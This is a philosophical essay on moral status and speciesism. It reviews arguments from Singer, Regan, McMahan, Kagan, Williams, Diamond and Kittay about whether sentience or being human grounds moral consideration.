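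The argument usually starts with a footnote that Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, published in 1789, when British colonists still held slaves. Bentham compared the way the law treated slaves with the way it treated animals, and asked what could justify drawing a line around our own species. He rejected reason and speech because a grown horse or dog is more rational, and better at communicating, than a month-old baby. Even if that were false, he wrote, we should ask not whether animals can reason or talk "but, Can they suffer?"

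Singer (1986) argues in *All Animals Are Equal* that the capacity to suffer differs from other abilities because a being must have it to have interests at all. A being has interests only if its life can go well or badly for it. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against the stone's interests, because nothing he does could affect its welfare. If he torments a mouse, it suffers, so it has an interest in being left alone. In *Animal Liberation Now*, Singer adds that the capacity to suffer is also sufficient for having an interest, since any being that can suffer has at least an interest in not suffering.

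Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests gives the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. He reaches it by asking what people mean when they call all humans equal. Humans differ in intelligence, kindness, strength and even sensitivity to pain, so people can't mean that all humans are alike. He concludes that equality must be a rule about how to treat people, whatever their abilities. He then asks how greater intelligence can entitle humans to exploit animals if it does not entitle one human to exploit another.

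The argument so far is short:

1. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. Equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
3. So a pig's suffering deserves as much weight as equal suffering in a human.

Few people would deny step 1, so the dispute is over "whoever has them" in step 2. Singer is right that human equality cannot rest on equal abilities, but it could still rest on being human. He replies that racists also favour their own group simply because it is theirs. Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether being human matters in itself, and several philosophers have argued that it does.

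### Equal consideration without equal treatment

Like Horta's two patients who need different drugs, beings with equal claims may need different treatment. Concern for children means teaching them to read, while a pig may need only other pigs, enough food and room to roam. The same act can also affect two beings differently. In *Animal Liberation*, Singer points out that a slap a horse barely notices would hurt a baby badly, so the baby's greater pain counts for more.

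Mental abilities can also change how much a being suffers. A woman who learns that scientists will experiment on her next month suffers a month of dread that a mouse would not. But a captured wild animal may be more frightened than a human prisoner, because nobody can explain to it that it will be safe.

The principle also does not make all lives equally valuable. Singer objects only to drawing the boundary of the right to life exactly around our own species.

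### The argument from species overlap

Many people who put humans first would justify this by saying that humans can reason, talk or act morally. The standard answer is the argument from species overlap. Dombrowski (2022), in *Porphyry, the Argument from Species Overlap, and Rationality*, traces it to Porphyry, a third-century philosopher who was arguing against the Stoic view that people owe justice only to rational beings. Porphyry observed that many humans live by their senses alone, without intellect or reason, and thought it absurd to deny justice to the ox that pulls the plough.

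Philosophers often call this the argument from marginal cases. According to Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap*, one of its opponents coined that name. Horta objects to the name because the humans described as marginal are as human as anyone else, and the argument would be pointless if they were not.

One way to set it out, using a pig as the animal, is this:

1. A being's moral status depends only on its own capacities.
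2. Some humans have no morally relevant capacity that a pig lacks.
3. So those humans do not have a higher moral status than a pig.
4. Those humans have a high moral status, which forbids others to eat them or do harmful experiments on them.
5. So a pig has a high moral status too.

Anyone who accepts steps 1 to 3 must either raise the status of pigs or lower the status of some humans. Only step 4 gives a reason to raise the pigs' status instead. Singer forces the choice by asking whether a scientist who experiments on animals would use an orphaned human infant if that were the only way to save many lives. He makes the infant an orphan to leave out the parents' feelings. Adult apes, cats and mice are more aware of what is happening to them than an infant is and, as far as anyone can tell, at least as sensitive to pain. A scientist who would use them but not the infant is therefore favouring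 his own species.

The argument counts against reason and language as grounds of moral status, but it does not by itself show that sentience is the right one. Dombrowski presents sentience as a sensible middle course between reason, which leaves out babies, and mere life, which would make mowing the lawn a moral problem. But a criterion is not correct just because it lies between two bad ones. Singer gives a better reason for stopping at sentience, which is that a being that cannot feel has no interests to consider. Permanently unconscious patients lack sentience, so it does not cover every human either.

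### Which steps to deny

Someone could reject step 1 and claim that status depends on a being's kind or its relationships. Horta thinks the argument from species overlap applies to relationships too, because some humans have nobody who cares about them and some people are closer to their dogs than to most humans. His argument works against personal bonds, but not against a relationship that every human automatically has, such as belonging to the human community. It is hard to see, though, how that relationship differs from being human.

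Others would reject step 2 because a baby has the potential to reason and a pig does not. Singer answers that a fetus has the same potential, and so, arguably, do a sperm and an egg considered together. The sperm and egg are a weak example, since they are not yet an individual that could develop. His better answer is that an appeal to potential does not protect a human with severe and irreversible brain damage. A religious person could instead say that all humans have souls and no pigs do. Horta regards such claims as question-begging because nobody can check them.

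A few philosophers reject step 4. Michael Tooley argued in the 1970s that killing an infant is not wrong in itself, because an infant has no sense of its own existence over time. More often, those who reject it look for another reason to protect the humans concerned. Peter Carruthers, who thinks morality consists of rules that rational agents would agree on, would give all humans rights partly because excluding some could lead to abuse of others. Horta (2010), in *El fracaso de las respuestas al argumento de la superposición de especies*, calls this kind of protection "honorary" and argues that it fails. A theory that forbids torturing babies only because of what torturers might do next does seem to miss the main reason, which is that the suffering is bad for the baby.

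Jaquet argues in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, without relying on step 2, that a feature can justify only discrimination based on that very feature. If language is what matters, it justifies favouring those who can talk, not humans as such, even if all humans and no animals could talk. This seems right about what matters in itself, but lawmakers may still have practical reasons to use species as a rough proxy for something harder to measure.

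### Regan's criterion

Tom Regan, the American philosopher who wrote *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), also argued from species overlap, but he did not ground rights in sentience alone. He gave equal "inherent value" to every "subject-of-a-life". Edwards reports in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth* that a subject-of-a-life has beliefs, desires, memory, emotions and a sense of its own future, can act to achieve its goals, and has a life that goes well or badly for it, whatever its usefulness to others. Regan thought that normal mammals a year old or more clearly qualify, and would give many other animals the benefit of the doubt.

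An animal that felt pain but had no memory or sense of the future would be sentient without being what Regan calls a subject-of-a-life. Dorf (2016), in *Life Plan, Subject of a Life, or Sentience*, points out that Regan's criterion would not protect such an animal from unnecessary pain. Regan called the criterion sufficient but not necessary, so he could find other grounds for protecting beings that fail it. He suggested, for example, that protecting newborn babies fosters a culture of respect for individual rights. Dorf agrees that we should protect babies but finds this reason troubling, because babies have interests of their own. Their sentience is a simpler and better explanation of why we should protect them.

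Edwards objects that every ability on Regan's list comes in degrees, so it is unclear why all subjects-of-a-life should have exactly equal value. Singer avoids this problem because he gives equal weight only to similar interests and does not claim that the beings who have them are of equal worth.

### Too many beings, and too little evidence

If insects are sentient, the sentience criterion may include too much. Insects vastly outnumber people, so their combined interests could outweigh all human interests even if each insect counted for very little. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, calls one version of this problem the "rebugnant conclusion" in a 2023 paper of that name. In this version, a huge population of small animals could be better than a small population of large ones. Sebo argues that utilitarians should accept such implications in theory but might avoid some of them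 in practice.

Defenders of sentience who are not utilitarians have an easier reply. The problem comes from adding up small harms, and they can count an insect's pain without believing that enough tiny pains outweigh a human death. Equal consideration also applies only to equal interests, and an ant's worst pain may be slight. According to the University of Melbourne's *Peter Singer's fresh take on Animal Liberation*, Singer discusses evidence that some insects may be sentient but thinks it very unlikely that plants are.

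It is also hard to find out which beings are sentient, but pain matters just as much when it is hard to detect, as it does in a patient who cannot speak. Jonathan Birch, whose review led ministers to add lobsters to the British sentience law, proposes a way to act despite the uncertainty in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He would have governments consider precautions in proportion to the risk when the evidence shows a realistic possibility that a being is sentient and is good enough to help people work out how to protect it. His proposal starts from the claim that nobody should cause sentient beings suffering without good reason. This is weaker than the claim that only sentient beings matter, and people with very different moral views can accept it.

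Sebo goes further in *The Moral Circle* (2025) and argues that we should give some weight to any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering. One way to do this is to multiply the chance that a being can suffer by how much it would suffer if it can. Suppose a shrimp has a 20% chance of feeling pain, and that its pain would be a tenth as intense as a pig's in the same situation. Its expected suffering is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the pig's, so a harm to 50 shrimp would count as much as the same harm to one pig. The result depends on figures that nobody can estimate with much confidence. The method also gives great weight to very small chances when enough animals are involved, which is a serious reason to prefer Birch's threshold.

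### Beings that feel nothing good or bad

Requiring sentience may also exclude beings that matter morally. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They are conscious and pursue goals, but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Chalmers thinks it would clearly be wrong to kill one just to shorten a commute by an hour, and concludes that sentience is not necessary for moral status. In *How to Count Animals* (2019), Shelly Kagan also denies that sentience is necessary, arguing that a being with its own aims and preferences would matter even if it had no experiences at all.

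A defender of sentience can reply that when we try to imagine a Vulcan, we instead picture someone who would be disappointed to lose her future. A Vulcan would feel no disappointment, and if nothing is ever good or bad from its point of view, thwarting its goals doesn't harm it.

Not everyone who starts from Singer's argument can give this reply. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) discusses a form of utilitarianism that counts the satisfaction of preferences rather than experiences of happiness and suffering. A Vulcan has preferences, so it would have interests on that view, and the contrast between the stone and the mouse would no longer show that only sentient beings have interests. Singer has since adopted a view on which only experiences count. This makes his position consistent again, but he still has to explain Chalmers's verdict. The claim that sentience is enough for moral status is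 therefore much safer than the claim that only sentience is enough.

Permanently unconscious humans are a harder case for many people, as the participants who protected such patients more than puppies showed. Someone under anaesthetic isn't a problem for the view, because she still has the capacity for sentience. When a patient has lost that capacity for good, a defender of sentience can appeal to the patient's earlier wishes, the family and the risk of a wrong diagnosis. These are good reasons to treat the patient with care, but they don't show that she can now be harmed. Anyone who is sure that she can be needs another ground for moral status.

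### Some status or full status?

Sentience might be enough to give a being some moral status but not the full status that people claim for humans. In *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, Lloyd (2021) describes Kagan's position that a harm to a typical human is morally worse than an equally severe harm to a lower animal, even apart from questions of fair distribution. On this view, a person's toothache would matter more than an equally painful toothache in a mouse.

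A defender of equal consideration can answer that giving human harms extra weight counts human abilities twice. Those abilities already affect how much someone can gain or lose, so Kagan needs a further reason to give extra weight to the same amount of harm. He appeals to intuitions about imagined cases, but Lloyd denies that these intuitions support him. Such cases can easily mislead us, because a person's toothache usually spoils a day's work as well, and so does more harm than the pain alone.

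This answers only part of the objection. The fact that a mouse feels pain gives us a reason not to hurt it, but does not explain why it should have the protection against being sacrificed to prevent greater pain elsewhere that comes with full moral status. Utilitarians such as Singer deny that anyone has such absolute protection. Those who think humans have it must either extend it to mice or, as Regan did, ground it in something besides sentience.

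### A pig and an infant

Suppose a pig and an orphaned infant are in equally intense pain that will last an hour and do no lasting damage, and there is only one dose of painkiller. On Singer's principle their claims are equal, and a coin toss would be a fair way to choose. If the pig's pain were worse, the pig should get the dose. Many people would still give it to the infant, but they need a reason beyond how much each can feel. They can't appeal to intelligence, since the pig may well be the more intelligent of the two. Even Kagan's ranking favours the infant only if the infant's status depends on something more than its present abilities.

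Now suppose that the pig and the infant will both die painlessly without medicine, and there is enough for only one. Sentience no longer settles the choice, because we can't tell from sentience alone what a painless death takes away. Philosophers have given several accounts of that loss. The table applies them to made-up figures. The pig would otherwise live 15 more years and the infant 80, and all of those years would be equally good.

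| What makes death bad | Loss to the pig | Loss to the infant | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good years it takes away | 15 | 80 | Infant |
| Those years, weighted by the individual's mental connection to its future | 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 | 80 × 0.1 = 8 | Infant, barely |
| The desires about the future that it frustrates | A few, or none | None | Pig, or neither |
| Nothing, if it is painless | 0 | 0 | Neither |

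McMahan has defended a version of the weighted account. He thinks a newborn has a weaker interest in its future than the number of years suggests, because it will remember nothing of its present life and cannot look forward to anything. The result is very sensitive to the weights. If the infant's weight were 0.05, its loss would be 4 and the pig would come first.

If only total happiness counts, a farmer who painlessly kills a happy pig and raises another in its place has made nothing worse. In *Taking Life*, Singer suggests that beings who want to go on living are not replaceable in this way, while conscious beings with no desires about their future may be. He acknowledges that if such animals are replaceable, so are humans at the same mental level, including clones that doctors might engineer to have the minds of infants and keep as organ donors.

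Dorf finds the appeal to life plans unconvincing. He argues that someone who dies suddenly never experiences the frustration of her plans, and that she loses the rest of her life, just as an animal does. He adds that the appeal implies that people may painlessly kill a healthy orphan, a result he calls monstrous. But if the loss of future life is what matters, the infant usually has more to lose than the pig, so we still have to compare lives.

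Regan gave all subjects-of-a-life equal value, but he still compared how much they lose by dying. He imagined a lifeboat with four humans and a dog, in which one of them has to go overboard or all will die. Regan would throw out the dog, and even a million dogs to save one human, because death deprives a human of more opportunities for satisfaction. Edwards replies that if the dog and the humans really have equal value, they should draw straws. Regan's position is not contradictory, since two beings can have an equal claim to respect and still stand to lose different amounts, but their equal value then plays no part in deciding who dies.

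Bentham, who asked whether animals can suffer, saw no objection to eating them, since he thought they were "never the worse for being dead". Singer is less sure, and said in an interview for the New York radio programme *Updating Animal Rights* (WNYC) that he could refute every defence of factory farming but could not clearly refute some views about killing animals that have good lives.

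## Arguments for giving weight to being human

Someone who would give the last dose of painkiller to an orphaned infant rather than a pig in equal pain needs a reason other than what the two can feel or think. The obvious reason is that the infant is human. Some philosophers defend this reason by connecting humanity with rationality. Others treat it as a tie between humans, like kinship, and a few see it only as a safe rule to follow. These defences differ in whom they protect and leave out.

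### Sharing the nature of a rational species

Carl Cohen, who defended animal experiments, connected rights with the capacity for moral judgment but denied that this capacity is "a test to be administered to human beings one by one". In his view, a woman whose disability prevents her from making moral judgments keeps her rights because she belongs to a kind that makes such judgments. John Finnis, a natural law philosopher, similarly counts as a person anyone who belongs to a kind with a rational nature. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks we can wrong any being whose kind is normally capable of holding attitudes for reasons. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, calls this the "nature-of-the-kind" argument. It is the ethical counterpart of the typical capacity hypothesis, which found little support among the people who chose between humans and Atlans.

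The argument works better as a claim about a creature's nature than as a claim about the average abilities of its species, because it is unclear why other people's abilities should raise anyone's status. An eagle without eyes lacks something that belongs to being an eagle, which is not true of a worm. In the same way, a human who cannot reason is unable to realise her nature, while a dog that cannot reason is a complete dog. Her disability does not change her nature, so she has the same nature, and therefore the same status, as other humans. The argument even covers an anencephalic infant, who is born without the cerebral hemispheres of the brain.

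Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen's 'Kind' Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, argues that Cohen's principle seems to imply absurd conclusions, such as that a student who fails every test should pass the course if her classmates are passing, or that a visitor becomes a convicted criminal by walking into a prison. Nobis adds that Cohen's strategy would give rights to animals, because everyone belongs to many kinds. A pig and a judge are both sentient beings, and some sentient beings make moral judgments, so by Cohen's reasoning the pig would have the judge's rights too. Cohen's defenders can reply that a species shapes how its members develop, while a class of students or a crowd in a prison does not. This reply answers the examples, but they still have to explain how a species gives each of its members a rational nature.

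One argument for giving weight to being human is that all humans share a rational nature. McMahan denies that they do. People belong to our species because of their ancestry, their genes or their ability to interbreed with other humans, depending on which definition biologists use. Some humans cannot reason and never could, so reason is common among humans but not essential to being one. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan adds that "nature" must here mean what humans are supposed to be like. If it meant what nearly all humans are like, a woman free of some nearly universal vice would be failing to realise her nature, and nobody believes that. Defenders of the argument can accept that "nature" carries a value judgment, but then they assume much of what they set out to prove.

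The argument also has unattractive results when someone is better than the rest of her kind. McMahan supposes that the Christian doctrine of original sin is true, so all human beings have a sinful nature and deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them. He then imagines a woman whom God has created without original sin and who has never heard of Jesus. If what she deserves depends on her kind, God should send her to Hell, but most people would expect a just God to consider what she herself is like. A defender might reply that punishment and moral status work differently, but on this doctrine people inherit sin as part of human nature, which is how the defender thinks they get their rational nature.

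In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), McMahan argues against a theory of misfortune on which a creature is badly off if its life falls well below what the normal capacities of its species make possible. He imagines the Superchimp, a chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to have the mind of a normal ten-year-old child. Suppose that brain damage reduces the Superchimp to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. The theory implies that it is no worse off than they are, although it has plainly lost a great deal.

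The same difficulty affects moral status. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan considers an animal whose unusual genes have made it self-conscious and autonomous, and he expects most people to rank it above other animals and perhaps level with us. On a view that bases status strictly on kind, it would rank with its relatives. Scanlon avoids this result by saying that we can wrong *at least* the beings whose kind normally has the relevant capacity, so an exceptional animal could still qualify through its own abilities. But then the abilities of others of its kind can raise an individual's status and never lower it, which needs explaining.

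McMahan also imagines that the Superchimp's intelligence is heritable and that clever chimpanzees come to outnumber ordinary ones. The ordinary chimpanzees are now impaired members of a clever species. On the misfortune theory they have become unfortunate, and on the kind view they would gain a higher moral status, although nothing about them has changed. Calling the clever chimpanzees a new species does not avoid this result, because humans with heritable cognitive impairments would then be a separate species too. Someone who thinks that numbers have no effect on a creature's nature can still resist this conclusion, but she must then explain what does determine that nature, and she cannot get the answer from biology.

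### Genes for moral agency

S. Matthew Liao tries to show that virtually all human beings have rights without appealing to species. On his account, an individual has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, which is the set of genes that would normally lead to the ability to act on moral reasons. This basis differs from potential, because a child with irreversible brain damage still has the genes even though she has lost her potential to become a moral agent. An extraterrestrial with an equivalent basis would also have rights, so the account is not speciesist.

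The philosopher Christopher Grau objected that Liao's account leaves out people whose genes never equipped them for moral agency, who are among the humans that the argument from species overlap is about. He also objected that it gives rights to entities that intuitively should not have them, such as a frozen embryo, which has the same genes as the adult it might become. Grau advised Liao to adopt something closer to traditional speciesism. Liao defends the account against these objections in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*. The hardest one to answer is that genes seem valuable only because of what they produce. If moral agency is what matters, it is unclear why a being that can never have it should gain the same rights from having the genes for it.

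### What a being could have been

Shelly Kagan once found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling but came to doubt it. In a lecture described in the Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he argued that nobody thinks Superman matters less for not being human, so species cannot be what people really care about. He concluded that people are "personists", who give more weight to persons than to other beings.

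Simple personism excludes infants and people with severe cognitive impairments. Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, therefore suggests that most people accept modal personism, on which it also matters whether a being could have been a person. ("Modal" means concerning what is possible or necessary.) A man whose brain was damaged at birth is not a person in the capacity sense and never will be, but he could have been one, while a pig could not. The view fits ordinary judgments well and treats intelligent aliens fairly. Kagan is not confident that anyone can adequately defend it, and says only that it deserves further consideration.

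One of McMahan's own examples gives some support to the idea that what a being could have been matters morally. Two infants have the same limited minds and the same poor prospects, one because of brain damage and the other because its brain was limited from the start. If surgeons could help only one, McMahan thinks it would seem more important to repair the damaged brain than to enhance the other. What the infant could have been therefore does seem to matter, but here it matters to how much the infant has lost. It is a further step to say that the infant also has a higher moral status.

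David DeGrazia rejects that step. He compares the modal person to a kicker in American football, who gets no points for a field goal that he missed but might have made. DeGrazia also finds it hard to believe that one of two equally impaired infants has a higher status only because its impairment had a different cause. And if scientists learn to turn dogs into persons by genetic therapy, ordinary dogs will be beings that could have been persons, so by that reasoning their status would rise even if they never received the therapy.

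Modal personism also covers fewer humans than it first appears to. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan (2015) points out that a person who already exists can survive in a severely impaired condition, but this doesn't show that a person could have begun life in a body without the genes for a brain that supports a person's mind. In his view, different genes would in some cases have produced somebody else. In those cases, the impaired human could not have been a person, so modal personism does not raise her moral status. The view also has awkward implications for abortion. If each of us was once a fetus, then a healthy aborted fetus could have been a person, and modal personism would give it a higher status than many supporters of abortion rights would accept.

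In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer replies that Kagan misconstrued his argument. He takes Kagan's alternative to be that a being's interests count for more if the typical adults of its species are persons, and points out that natural law philosophers have long held this view and others have long criticised it. Singer's formulation differs from Kagan's in the case that troubles McMahan, a human whose genes ruled out personhood, because she still belongs to a species whose typical adults are persons. Kagan's supporters can include her by adopting Singer's formulation, but they then face the problems of the nature-of-the-kind argument.

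Modal personism most lacks an explanation of why possibility should matter. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, a reply to Kagan, concludes that nobody is likely to get much beyond the bare intuition. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* is more sympathetic and defends what its author considers the best version of the view, but it also raises some problems that are harder to answer.

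### Loyalty to the human species

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that the search for such a hidden quality was a mistake. In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from the end of his life, he argues that "she's human" is a good reason without further justification. People who prefer humans need only believe that humans matter more to us, which he calls "hardly surprising", and not that humans matter more to the universe, which he says has no point of view. This is species-relativism, the attitude that many participants in the rescue experiments expected of both humans and Atlans.

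Singer would call giving weight to being human a prejudice like racism. Williams replies that few racists have offered a person's race as a complete reason for treating them worse. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character that helped to keep them in power. But if we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we try to save them without needing to know anything more about them. Williams also rejects the usual rationalisations for putting humans first, such as the idea that having literature and technology entitles us to eat other animals.

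He adds that animals will never ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A man who thinks that way about women is already prejudiced, because women can answer him. This distinguishes animals from oppressed human groups, but not from all humans. Infants and people with the most severe cognitive impairments cannot ask for a justification either, and they are the humans whose status is in dispute.

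Williams also asks his critics why self-awareness should be morally relevant if being human is not. Utilitarians may answer that only suffering ultimately matters, and many of them imagine an ideal observer who takes in all the world's suffering impartially. Williams thinks that sharing this observer's experience for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. He concludes that we could not stay sane without limits on our sympathy. He is probably right about that, but fairness doesn't require anyone to feel everyone's suffering. A nurse can give painkillers to the patients in most pain without feeling their pain, and she can apply the same rule to a pig and an infant. The ideal observer would also see the world's happiness, which is a reason not to destroy the planet.

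In his most famous argument, Williams imagines alien visitors who are benevolent, reasonable and more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. They find that cultural independence leads to conflict, so they plan to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks we would understand the resisters' appeal at once, because we already have the concept of loyalty to our species. We seldom notice it because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply. He then supposes that the aliens, knowing our history, conclude that things will never get better until we are gone. Collaborators who distrust every human prejudice may have to agree. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

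The example does not isolate loyalty to the species, because the resisters could object that nobody may remake a people's culture without consent or kill those who want to live. Those reasons would apply equally if the aliens were managing the Atlans, and a human who helped the Atlans resist would not be showing loyalty to humanity. To test species loyalty alone, we would need a case where the aliens wrong no one and humans still have a reason to favour each other. Singer replies more bluntly to the closing question, saying that people ask it in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubt look like treason.

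If loyalty to one's own kind needs no further justification, a white man could offer the same defence for favouring white people. Williams can condemn the lies and violence of racist movements, and he says people are right to be wary of them. But he compares the defenders of humanity to Basques protecting their culture, and he has less to say against a racist who tells no lies and simply prefers his own race. McMahan thinks shared species is much more like shared race than like parenthood, because parents have a close personal relationship with their children, while species and race are both biological categories. Shared culture or values can't explain the bond either, because the most severely impaired humans don't share them. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams on this point against Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu argues that Williams underestimates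 the similarities between speciesism and racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

The parallel with race shows that a sense of belonging cannot fully justify partiality, though it does not show that all partiality is wrong. Even if species loyalty is legitimate, it gives reasons only to humans, which is less than people usually want from it. McMahan observes that Martians would have no direct reason to treat a severely impaired human better than an animal with a similar mind, though they might do so out of respect for the humans who care about her, much as they might spare someone's pet. Williams himself accepts that opponents of speciesism "quite often have a point" about how we treat animals.

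### People at the table

In *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978), the American philosopher Cora Diamond objects to the way Singer and Regan argue that we should treat humans and animals with similar capacities alike. She observes that we don't regard our dead as food, and the reason isn't that eating them would harm their interests. A vegetarian who objects only to killing and suffering should have no problem with eating a cow killed by lightning, or a human who died the same way. We also hold funerals for newborn babies but not for puppies.

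According to Diamond, we learn what a human being is partly by sitting at a table where people eat animals: "We are around the table and they are on it." The idea we acquire this way includes the sense that every human has a human life to lead, however limited. It is not a biological idea. Someone moved by a severely impaired man's response to music may feel that they share a human fate with him. Diamond thinks this sense of a common life need not be grounded in any property that all humans have.

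McMahan asks what "human life" can mean if "human" is not a biological term. On Diamond's account, an impaired man who cannot reason has a human life with a terrible deprivation. McMahan's dog cannot reason either, but nobody describes the dog as having a deprived human life. The only difference seems to be that the man belongs to our species. As for the man's moving response to music, either some animals respond in moving ways too, or he has a higher mental capacity than any animal and so is not an example of a human with an animal's abilities.

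McMahan also doubts that our customs about corpses can settle whom we should respect. The Greek historian Herodotus describes the Callatians, who ate their dead fathers and were horrified that Greeks burned theirs. Both peoples respected their dead, but many societies have thought they owed no more respect to the corpses of other tribes than to those of animals. If they were prejudiced about who belonged, we could be too. McMahan would force himself to eat human flesh if a lunatic would otherwise kill his dog, and he thinks this would be right.

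Diamond is right that few people check a list of a human being's capacities before deciding to respect her. The participants who protected permanently unconscious patients more than puppies did not seem to do so. But describing how we came to think of humans cannot by itself show that we should continue to think that way. Diamond's approach is also less hostile to animals than it may sound. It allows people to see an animal as a "fellow creature", a companion in mortality, which can make eating it feel wrong without any theory of rights.

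### Family and dependency

Eva Feder Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, defends equal status for all humans whatever their abilities. *Eastern APA 2017 Whence Moral Personhood* (2017), on the Blog of the APA, describes her presidential address on the subject to a division of the American Philosophical Association. Martinič explains that, for Kittay, belonging to the human species is enough to make someone a moral equal, because "as humans, we are indeed a family". A family does not expel a daughter because she cannot learn to speak. Kittay has also stressed that everyone is "some mother's child". Each of us survived infancy because somebody cared for us, and treating a person as worthless also disregards the work of those who cared for her.

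This explains why a parent's bond with a disabled child should matter to outsiders. But people also raise dogs with great devotion. McMahan quotes a memoir by the philosopher George Pitcher, who adopted two strays with his partner and called them "our surrogate children". And a child whom everyone has abandoned surely matters as much as a child with loving parents. Kittay can include the abandoned child by saying that she belongs to the human family, but that appeals to species again and no longer relies on care. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Value of Relationships* (2025) instead grounds status in relationships and denies that species matters.

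Kittay also says that members of our species share a form of life, with its own hopes, fears and ways of knowing the world. The British philosopher Stephen Mulhall has a similar view, and he includes people who cannot take part in that life because of "the shocks and ills to which all human flesh and blood is heir". McMahan replies that if sharing this life requires language and culture, the most severely impaired humans do not share it. If it requires much less, some animals share it more fully than they do. A guide dog takes part in human society in ways that an unresponsive patient cannot. Our practice of including severely impaired people also cannot be what gives them their status, because many past societies hid them away in dismal institutions, and they did not matter less then.

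Kittay challenges the comparison itself, saying she does not know what it means for a human to have the cognition of an animal. McMahan answers with the example of a fetus whose brain stops developing at seven months. It has no capacity for self-consciousness, for understanding words or for social life, while an adult chimpanzee has some capacity for each. So some humans very likely have lesser abilities than some animals. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is much harder to be sure that any particular person does, since tests can miss unusual forms of thinking, especially in people who do not speak.

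The encyclopedia also reports that the philosophers Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas resist McMahan without answering him step by step. They argue that we can be more confident that all humans are moral equals, and superior to other animals, than that any argument against this is sound. Many people will be much more certain of human equality than of human superiority, and showing that equality among humans requires the inferiority of animals would take a separate argument. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* traces the dispute between Kittay and McMahan to deeply held convictions about who must belong to the community of equals, and recommends discussing those convictions directly.

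### Raising someone to be a person

The American philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum have developed an account in which relationships matter but species is not the starting point. They agree that typical adults owe their high moral status to sophisticated capacities. A baby lacks these capacities but can take part in what they call a person-rearing relationship, in which an adult brings up the child with the aim that she become a person. When a father plays at taking turns with his daughter, she is making a start on fairness without knowing it. A puppy might go through the same motions without making any such start. Jaworska and Tannenbaum think the capacity to take part in such activities has the same kind of value as an adult's mature capacities. Because the capacity is what counts, an orphan nobody is raising has the same status as a child with devoted parents.

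This is an attractive explanation of why babies matter more than dogs with similar minds. Jaworska and Tannenbaum try to extend it to people with severe impairments, which is harder because some of them will never become persons however well they are raised. If a father's hopes can transform what such a child does, why couldn't an owner's hopes do the same for a chimpanzee? Part of Jaworska and Tannenbaum's answer is that status can depend on what a being needs to flourish. But if human flourishing includes developing reason and chimpanzee flourishing does not, the standard is again the normal capacities of a species, and the Superchimp is again a problem. The account also seems to give no protection to humans who can't take part in any relationship, such as the permanently unconscious. Critics including DeGrazia have objected to its implications, but Jaworska and Tannenbaum deny that it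 has them. They also apply it to imaginary dogs with enhanced minds, so it does not restrict high status to humans.

### A clear line as a precaution

A person could reject all these arguments and still want laws that protect every human equally. Officials misjudge other people's minds, and some have motives to do so. Anyone can tell that a patient is human, but how much she understands is open to dispute. A rule that covers all humans gives nobody the power to decide whether she counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even a utilitarian might favour treating all humans as if they had full moral status, because denying it to some would cause harm. This reasoning is sound, though whether a clear line has in fact prevented abuse is a question for historians.

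Who counts as human is less clear at the beginning of life. Williams thought that being human matters but denied that a fertilised egg is already a human being, any more than a cow's embryo is a cow. He recalls the philosopher Jonathan Glover telling an opponent of abortion that someone promised a chicken dinner could complain if served an omelette of fertilised eggs. So people who agree that every human being has rights may still disagree about when those rights begin.

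A bigger limitation is that caution supports a minimum level of protection for humans but gives no reason against protecting animals. A country could forbid all harmful experiments on people who cannot consent and also forbid factory farming. McMahan considers whether partiality for our species is useful and thinks its overall effects are bad, because it benefits a fairly small number of severely impaired humans, while the accompanying habit of regarding animals as resources harms vast numbers of animals. That is a good argument against the habit but not against the rule protecting humans, since people can give up the habit and keep the rule.

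The table compares the defences. A "stand-in" means that species matters only because it goes together with something else.

| Defence | Does it cover all humans? | Does it admit intelligent non-humans? | Is species the ground or a stand-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the kind (Cohen, Finnis, Scanlon) | Yes | Yes, if their species is rational; a lone clever animal needs another argument | Stand-in for a rational nature |
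| Genetic basis (Liao) | Nearly all, but not those without the genes for moral agency | Yes | Stand-in for the genes |
| Modal personism (Kagan) | Not those whose genes ruled out their being persons, if McMahan is right about identity | Yes | Stand-in for possible personhood |
| Loyalty (Williams) | Yes, but only as a reason for other humans | As beings we must reason with, but not as members of our group | Ground |
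| Shared human life (Diamond) | Yes | Possibly, as fellow creatures | Ground, if "human" has its everyday meaning and not a biologist's |
| Human family (Kittay) | Yes | Not as members of the family | Ground |
| Person-rearing (Jaworska and Tannenbaum) | Not those unable to take part in a relationship | Yes | Stand-in, unless flourishing depends on species |
| Caution | Yes, with disputes about when life as a human being begins | Yes, if lawmakers choose to include them | Stand-in for a judgment that officials might abuse |

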